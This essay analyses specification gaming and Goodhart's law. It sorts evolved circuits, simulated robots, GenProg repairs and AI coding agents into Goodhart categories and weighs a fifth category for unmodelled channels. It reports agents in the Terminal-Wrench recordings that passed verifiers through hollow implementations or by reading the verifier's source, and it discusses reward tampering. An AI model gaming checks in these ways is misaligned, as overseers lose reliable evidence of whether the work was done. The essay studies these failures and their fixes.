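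Another way to separate drift from attack is to ask whether the evaluator stays intact. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a *Goodhart regime*, in which an agent games a fixed evaluation system, with a *Campbell regime*, in which it spends effort on making its outputs harder to assess. The paper offers its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures. Most of the evolved designs belong to the Goodhart regime, and Sims and others dealt with them by improving the evaluator. The brake programs that returned "not-a-number" and AlphaEvolve's irregular functions are harder to place. The evaluator could not assess them properly, as in the Campbell regime, but the brake programs at least could not have been trying to confuse it.

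### The same channel under selection and under an agent

Manheim and Garrabrant's concept of an ignored additional cause already covers an unmodelled channel that affects the score but not the goal, and their X is the same variable as C. The category then depends on who uses the channel. Under selection alone, the failure is regressional or extremal, never causal. If an agent finds a cause that was "unobserved or constant" in the regulator's model and changes it, the result is a normal cobra effect, which is both adversarial and causal.

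In the toy example, C is zero for all 10,000 ordinary designs, so the example meets the condition for the cobra effect exactly and lacks only the agent.

If Layzell had also paid a student according to the fitness score, the student could have noticed the PCs, worked out that a long copper track would serve as an aerial, and built the same radio, switch for switch. The two circuits would have the same M, G and C, and shielding the board would defeat both, but the evolved circuit would be an extremal failure and the student's an adversarial one. The difference matters once the board is shielded, because the student would probably look for another source of signals, while evolution would find one only if mutations happened to lead there.

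Treating evolution as selection is reasonable as long as mutation is blind to how the score works. This is less clearly true of AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to write new programs based on high-scoring ones. If the model placed dips at the checker's sample points because it had worked out where they were, it would have found and used an overlooked cause much as the student did. If it only varied successful functions until one scored well, it did what evolution does, though the resulting function could be identical.

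### Each case sorted

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online commentary, suggested sorting the many collected examples of AI systems gaming their objectives into the four categories. The table does this for the main cases here and counts evolution and training as selection.

| Case | Closest category | Reason | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | None, if the goal was only to separate the tones | The channel did the job that the score measured | Regressional and extremal, if the goal was a portable circuit |
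| Circuits that passed the tone straight through | Extremal, model insufficiency | The calibration left out a small difference in the integrator's response | Hardly extreme, since it mattered only while no honest circuit scored higher |
| Radio circuits | Extremal, change in regime | C appears once a circuit connects to an aerial | Causal, if loading a circuit counts as an intervention |
| Gate that used the oscilloscope | Extremal, change in regime | The gate worked only with the instrument attached | Causal, since Layzell's own measuring added the cause |
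| Oscillators tuned to ten transistors | Regressional | Transistors always vary, and the test sampled one set | Extremal, if ordinary designs tolerate the variation |
| Twitching swimmers and tiny soft robots | Extremal, model insufficiency | The simulator's error grew with speed or with the length of the time step | None |
| Self-striking jumpers and wall-walking robots | Extremal, change in regime | The fault took effect only in certain contacts | None |
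| Creatures that toppled or stood tall | Extremal, model insufficiency | Speed and height tracked skill only among bodies of ordinary shape | None |
| Aircraft brakes | Extremal, change in regime | The penalties stopped tracking the landing once a value was no longer a number | None |
| Overlapping carbon atoms | Extremal, model insufficiency | The formula was sound only near tested distances | None |
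| Thick lens and chaotic rock layouts | Extremal, through an ignored cause of the goal | The score was accurate but left out what experts take for granted | None |
| Gait chosen on a few simulated floors | Regressional | A fresh sample of floors would correct the score | None |
| Box-surfing seekers | Extremal, change in regime | The movement rule was harmless until a seeker stood on a box | Adversarial, if the seeker has goals |
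| Hiders that ran away with a box | Extremal, through an ignored cause of the goal | Nobody had scored staying in the arena | Adversarial, if the hider has goals |
| AlphaEvolve's irregular functions | Extremal, model insufficiency | Sample points represent smooth functions well and spiky ones badly | Adversarial, if the language model aimed at the checker |

Most of the rows fall in the extremal category because it covers any relation that holds for familiar designs and fails for unfamiliar ones, whatever the cause. Another question in the commentary is whether quite different examples belong in the same category. The swimmers and the lens are a fair case of this, since more accurate physics fixed the swimmers but would not have helped with the lens.

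### Whether the tone discriminator failed at all

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. If Thompson's goal was only to separate the two tones, his circuit both met the specification and achieved the intended outcome. In that case C is zero and there was no Goodhart effect.

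The stray effect in the silicon raised the score by making the circuit separate the tones, so it affected both the metric and the goal. It therefore isn't an ignored additional cause either, because such a cause affects only one of them.

If the goal was a portable circuit, fitness in the second region of the chip can stand in for G, and the champion's 7 percent loss there puts its C at about 0.07. Another circuit did better in that region, so the circuit with the highest M did not have the highest G, though it was still good. This is the usual pattern of regressional Goodhart, with the quirks of one patch of silicon as the noise. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting, in which a system adapts too closely to the examples used to score it, as a special case of Goodhart's law, and Thompson's search scored circuits on only one patch.

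The circuit's sensitivity to temperature, by contrast, is an extremal effect. A conventional chip that works at 31 °C will almost certainly work at 43 °C, so a test at one temperature is normally good evidence about the other, but the search reached a kind of circuit for which it isn't. Both effects are mild compared with the radio, which did none of the work Layzell wanted. The most famous of these experiments is therefore one of the weakest examples of Goodhart's law.

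### The same difficulty with coding agents

AI agents that write code bring back the question of who or what is exploiting the gap. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* applies the four categories to Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recordings in which agents work on command-line tasks and a program called a verifier checks the result. Many of the agents passed the verifier without doing the task. The paper assigns several kinds of exploit to categories:

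- *Hollow implementation*, which satisfies the verifier but not the purpose of the task, is extremal, and so is *output spoofing*. There are 2,243 recordings of the hollow kind.
- *Structural extraction*, in which the agent reads the verifier's source code to get the expected outputs, is adversarial.
- *Constraint loophole*, in which the agent keeps to the letter of the specification and violates its intent, is causal.

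The hollow implementations could equally be classed as causal Goodhart. The paper's example of that category is a language model that writes passing tests without the development effort that normally connects tests with correct code, and a hollow implementation skips that effort too. The description of a constraint loophole fits nearly every exploit in the collection.

The paper also defines adversarial Goodhart as an optimizer actively exploiting the gap between proxy and goal. This definition does not mention the optimizer having goals of its own, so an evolved radio might qualify. One of the paper's examples goes further and treats the training signal as the adversary, because the signal has taught a model to agree with ambiguous requests instead of questioning them.

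Unlike with bit strings, there is some record of what these agents were trying to do. Terminal-Wrench obtained the hacks by adding text to the agents' prompts that encouraged hacking. An agent that read the verifier's source and one that wrote a hollow implementation had therefore received the same encouragement, yet the paper classes the first as adversarial and the second as extremal. It assigns these labels by technique, although Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of the adversarial category depends on the agent's aims.

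*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* proposes, as future work, labelling each recording with both its Goodhart category and the verifier defect that made the exploit possible. People would probably agree more easily on the defect, because a verifier that leaves its expected outputs where an agent can read them has the same flaw whether the agent looks for them or finds them by accident.

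## Whether an unmodelled channel is a separate kind of failure

Most of the evolved designs ended up in the extremal category, which is so broad that it explains little about why a particular design failed. A fifth category could be added for failures that come through an unmodelled channel. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, allows for more categories, since it proposes "(at least) four" mechanisms by which a proxy breaks under optimization. Nobody appears to have argued in print for this addition, or to have sorted the evolved radio, Sims's swimmers and Feldt's brake programs into the existing four, so the arguments on both sides come from work on related questions.

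### The case for a fifth category

Layzell's formula was a sensible way to score an oscillator. If nothing outside the circuit could have reached the output, a strong and steady 25 kHz signal would have meant that the circuit was oscillating. He was mistaken about what could affect the output, so he could have kept the formula and shielded the board. A basketball scout who judges players by height alone has a different problem, because height is a poor guide to skill however carefully the scout measures it.

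Krakovna and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake in simulated robots. One robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the bug is only one example of an underlying problem, "a failure of abstraction". A system that directs real traffic could likewise find a security hole in the routing software. Designers seldom write down the assumption that no such hole exists, because the possibility never occurs to them.

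Another argument is mathematical. Manheim and Garrabrant give each state in a set S one goal value and one score. Layzell's natural list of states was the possible switch settings, but the settings did not determine the score. Suppose that a radio circuit scores 2.3 when a nearby PC is on and 0 when it is off, while an oscillator scores 3 either way. Layzell's list has two entries, but there are four combinations of circuit and PC, and the single score he records for the radio cannot be right both when the PC is on and when it is off. The PC matters only because the search found a circuit with an aerial, so the variables the list needs depend on the search. If Bird and Layzell are right that nobody can list such influences beforehand, nobody can write out S beforehand either.

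The formalism can handle this objection if each state includes the room as well as the switches, since every state then has a single score again. The regulator doesn't have to know all of S, just as it doesn't have to know G. But it can no longer permit only the states that score above a threshold, as the paper describes. Layzell, for example, could choose a circuit but was not choosing which computers would be running near it.

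Lehman and colleagues describe a case from GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by comparing its output with target outputs stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave that candidate and all its peers perfect scores. A program's score now depended on which programs had run before it. This is harder to reconcile with a fixed set of states than the radio is, but it clearly fits an existing category, causal Goodhart by metric manipulation, because the candidate changed the test itself.

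The last argument is that an unmodelled channel can serve the goal, as the stray physics in Thompson's chip did. Lehman and colleagues give another example, a simulated robot arm called OSCAR-6. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution took five times as long, but the arm still learned to reach its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round.

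In a similar experiment, the researchers disabled a robot's gripper and rewarded the search for finding ways to move a small box to many different places. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper open and wedged the box inside. This succeeded if the goal was to move the box, but not if it was to learn what an arm could do without a working gripper.

Garrabrant's four categories all describe failures, so a helpful channel fits none of them. This is a good reason to study channels as a subject of their own, but not to add them as a category of failure, since some of them would be successes.

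A classification by effect could include both. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in a language model's training score into harmful, benign and beneficial. In the training method it analyses, an answer influences learning in proportion to how often the model already gives it. A common, mediocre answer can therefore keep the model from learning a rare, excellent one for an arbitrarily long time. A scorer that wrongly marks down the mediocre answer prevents this, so the true reward can rise faster than it would with a perfect scorer.

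Layzell's amplitude term had a comparable effect. It rewarded amplifiers that did not oscillate, and this helped produce both the ten oscillators and the radios.

### The case against

The four categories describe how the relation between score and goal breaks down, and an unmodelled channel is something that can cause the breakdown. The radio waves in Layzell's laboratory, for example, would have had a regressional effect if they had added a small random amount to every circuit's reading. Their effect was extremal when a circuit evolved a connection to an aerial. It would have been causal if Layzell had moved a PC closer to the board to raise the readings, and adversarial if a student paid according to the score had done so. A category for unmodelled channels would therefore overlap all four.

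A separate category for unmodelled channels would overlap most with extremal Goodhart. The regulator's account leaves out how a gauge behaves when the wind exceeds what the gauge can measure, and it also leaves out the damage done by a sackful of fertilizer. Mateusz, who classifies Goodhart failures as mistakes about a causal diagram, says that all of them come from misunderstanding causal relationships. On that view, a fifth category for missing causes would include nearly everything. Manheim and Garrabrant would make an exception for causal Goodhart, which in their windmill example needs no misunderstanding.

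A narrower definition might cover only missing variables, which would include the radio but exclude the swimmers. Mateusz separates errors of *structure* (a missing variable or link), *function* (the right variables with the wrong formula) and *randomness* (the wrong distribution of random values). The radio is an error of structure, because Layzell's account left out the PCs. The swimmers are an error of function, because Sims included speed and force but calculated them badly. The oscillators that needed their original ten transistors come closest to an error of randomness.

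Mateusz also mentions "invisible side channels", through which an action can have effects that the causal diagram omits. These are close to the proposed fifth category, but he does not treat them as a kind of error alongside errors about structure, function and randomness. He puts them in a separate list of reasons why someone's knowledge failed, and each reason can apply to any of those three.

Another difficulty is that the category would depend on what the designers knew. Lehman and colleagues report that a team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*, and the algorithm found two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the player lures an enemy off the platform, jumps with it, and collects points without losing a life. In the second, the player finishes the first level in a particular sequence, the platforms blink, and the player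 gains points rapidly. This bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, and even the game's original developers had not known about it.

Both exploits use a fault in the game that awards points the player hasn't earned. If the team had read about the older bug, only the newer one would count as an unmodelled channel. Extremal Goodhart also depends on people's knowledge, because it refers to the region where somebody has observed the metric. But it also requires the design itself to lie outside that region.

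### Other ways to divide the cases

Lehman and colleagues come closest to treating unmodelled channels as a separate kind of failure. They class the swimmers and Feldt's brakes as *unintended debugging*, apart from *misspecified fitness functions*, and mention Goodhart's law only in connection with the latter. They put Thompson's chip in a third group, for legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations.

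The radio would belong with the misspecified fitness functions, since no part of Layzell's board was faulty. But this distinction is hard to maintain, because the same group includes the GenProg candidate that deleted its target files, which exploited a flaw in the test code. The group also includes GenProg candidates that slept forever because the test limited only their processor time.

A second division concerns the formula for the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on four simulated tasks with nine deliberately flawed rewards, which they sorted into three kinds:

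- *Misweighting*: the reward counts the right things but gives them the wrong importance, such as too small a penalty for harsh acceleration.
- *Ontological error*: the reward uses a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- *Scope error*: the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, such as speed near one junction only.

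Five of the nine rewards led to a drop in the true reward, and in four of these the drop came suddenly as the agents' networks grew. In one task, smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a highway, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people on the ramp were stuck there.

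The radio fits two of these kinds. Layzell used a signal at the output as a proxy for generating one, which is an ontological error, and he measured it for 2 milliseconds in one room, which is an error of scope. The swimmers and the brakes fit none of them well, because Sims wanted fast swimmers and measured speed, and Feldt penalized the right failures. If simulated speed counted as a different quantity from real speed, every simulated test would contain an ontological error.

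Pan and colleagues encountered this gap in their own work. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, they rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's score as the true reward. More capable agents generally did better on both measures, so Pan and colleagues recorded no misalignment. Yet some agents triggered a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, which earned a high reward for survival. The three kinds of error are all differences between the formula for the proxy reward and the formula for the true reward, and the bug changed neither.

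The third division is between gaming a reward and tampering with it. In *reward tampering*, a system changes whatever represents the objective, such as a reward function stored on a computer. Krakovna and colleagues list this as one of three problems, along with capturing the task in a reward and avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why the other two would matter if designers could capture the human concept of the task faithfully. Krakovna replied in the comments on the post that even a perfect reward depends on correct assumptions about the environment, and that the agent must not be able to alter the reward. She placed capturing the task in the *design specification*, the stated objective, and the other two problems in the *implementation specification*, which includes the code that runs.

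The nearest published equivalent of the proposed fifth category is therefore mistaken assumptions about the domain, which covers the radio, the swimmers and the brakes. But Krakovna adds that the post was an introduction for machine learning researchers and was not meant as a principled breakdown of the problem.

| Division | Radio | Twitching swimmers | Feldt's brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | Misspecified fitness function, by their definition | Unintended debugging | Unintended debugging |
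| Pan and colleagues | Ontological or scope error | No clear place | No clear place |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Mistaken assumption | Mistaken assumption | Mistaken assumption, close to tampering |
| Mateusz | Structure | Function | Function |

Only the first-row entries for the swimmers and the brakes are the researchers' own. The other entries apply the researchers' definitions. Feldt's brakes come close to tampering because, by his earlier account, the programs' "not-a-number" outputs entered the calculation of their penalties. The programs did not change the penalty rule, so they were still gaming it. The GenProg candidate did tamper, although it had no representation of a target.

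### Objections to the four categories themselves

An unmodelled channel would be a fifth category in a taxonomy that people already dispute. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional kind isn't really Goodhart's law, because the measure gets no worse when it becomes a target. If taller players are better on average at every height, selecting for height gives an imperfect result, but height is as good a guide as it was before. The paper favours a definition that counts only failures beyond those expected from an imperfect correlation. Under that definition, the radio and the swimmers would still count, but the gait that won on a few simulated floors might not.

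One answer is that Manheim and Garrabrant define the effect by the collapse of a statistical relationship, and the correlation among top scorers does shrink even when the noise is normally distributed. The author concedes that correlations usually shrink when one looks only at a narrow range, but doubts that Garrabrant had this in mind.

Another objection is that the categories mix two kinds of definition. Three are defined by statistics or causes and the adversarial one by agents, so it is hard to show that the four don't overlap or that they cover every case. The author has since accepted this as the best anyone can realistically do, but still finds the adversarial category far too broad and suggests dividing it by how the agent's incentives went wrong. In some cases the highest-rewarded outcome is bad, and in others it is right but the rewards along the way are misleading, as with an agent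 that learned to walk out of bounds because ending the episode early was better than risking more penalties.

Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already described the adversarial kind as less clear than the others. In later work on systems with several agents, he concluded that every such failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. So the taxonomy already contains one category, the adversarial one, that is identified by its cause and works through the other three. It is not obvious why an unmodelled channel can't have a category on the same terms.

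The difference is that an adversary, like the student paid by Layzell's score, looks for a way round the repair.

### Whether the repairs differ

A new category would be useful in practice if its failures needed a different fix from those in the existing categories. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives advice for each of its categories, and the cases can be compared with that advice.

For regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant recommends still choosing the option with the highest score, which is bad advice if that option is a radio or a lens 20 metres thick. He also suggests a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's, mainly to estimate the winner's true value. A test in another room would have exposed the radios, but to steer the search away from them, its result would have to count towards selection, as in Thompson's plan for ten chips.

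The advice for causal Goodhart is to choose among options by their scores instead of acting to raise a score. Garrabrant's example is choosing an algorithm by its results on test inputs, where the choice doesn't affect how well the algorithm performs. Layzell's search already worked this way and still produced radios, which supports treating the radios as a selection failure. The advice doesn't work for GenProg, because running a candidate to score it could alter the test. The fix in that case is to keep the target files where no candidate can reach them.

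Garrabrant offers little against adversarial Goodhart beyond keeping the metric secret, and expects that to fail against a much more intelligent adversary. Secrecy would also do nothing against evolution, because Thompson's bit strings never had any information about the formula that scored them.

Yet some evolved populations have needed repairs much like those for a clever opponent. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, a researcher in digital evolution, tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop copying when they received them.

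Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication, but only some of the time. One that did such a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and it could still benefit afterwards. He succeeded by tracking each line of descent during the run and removing any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. No program had a goal, but each earlier repair changed which programs survived, and selection then favoured those that exploited a remaining gap.

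The advice for extremal Goodhart is to choose an option that scores well without going far from the conditions in which the metric was reliable. Pan and colleagues propose a version of this in which a detector compares each new policy with a trusted one of moderate ability and flags unusual behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build the caution into training. They assume that score and goal have a correlation r in the situations that a trusted *reference policy* meets, and they train against the worst goal consistent with that correlation. Any new policy then improves on the reference policy by at least

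r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

Here m is how far the new policy's average score exceeds the reference policy's, χ² measures how differently the two policies behave, and both the score and the goal are in standard deviations under the reference policy.

Suppose that the correlation r is 0.9 and that a new policy always produces one situation. If the reference policy produces it a quarter of the time, χ² is 3, and with m = 1.5 the new policy is better by at least 0.97. If the reference policy produces it once in a thousand times, χ² is 999. Even with m = 3, the guaranteed improvement falls to −11, so the new policy could be far worse. If the reference policy never produces the situation, the correlation gives no information about it, and there is no limit to how bad the new policy could be.

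This protects against an unmodelled channel that nobody has identified, as long as the reference policy makes little or no use of it. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' policies did better in the worst case than those from an earlier method that also penalizes departures from the reference policy. Layzell had no such reference, because he started from random circuits that didn't oscillate. If Thompson had used conventional chip designs as his reference, the method would have ruled out the tone discriminator, because it penalizes unfamiliar designs whether their effects are useful or harmful.

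The researchers in these cases mostly made the score more accurate in the unfamiliar region instead. That is the natural fix for Manheim and Garrabrant's model insufficiency, so it doesn't call for a fifth category. The fixes also differ too much to define a new category, as the swimmers and the thick lens showed.

Garrabrant's advice doesn't include a way to find the missing influence. Thompson needed a light bulb to find his, Layzell needed an oscilloscope, and Schoenauer's team needed a geologist. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to look for loopholes as an opponent would. Researchers have to find the influence before they can say which category a failure belongs to, so an unmodelled channel makes more sense as a second label than as a fifth category. Calling the radio extremal explains why experience with ordinary circuits gave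 no warning of it, and engineers can use the name of the channel to work out what to shield.
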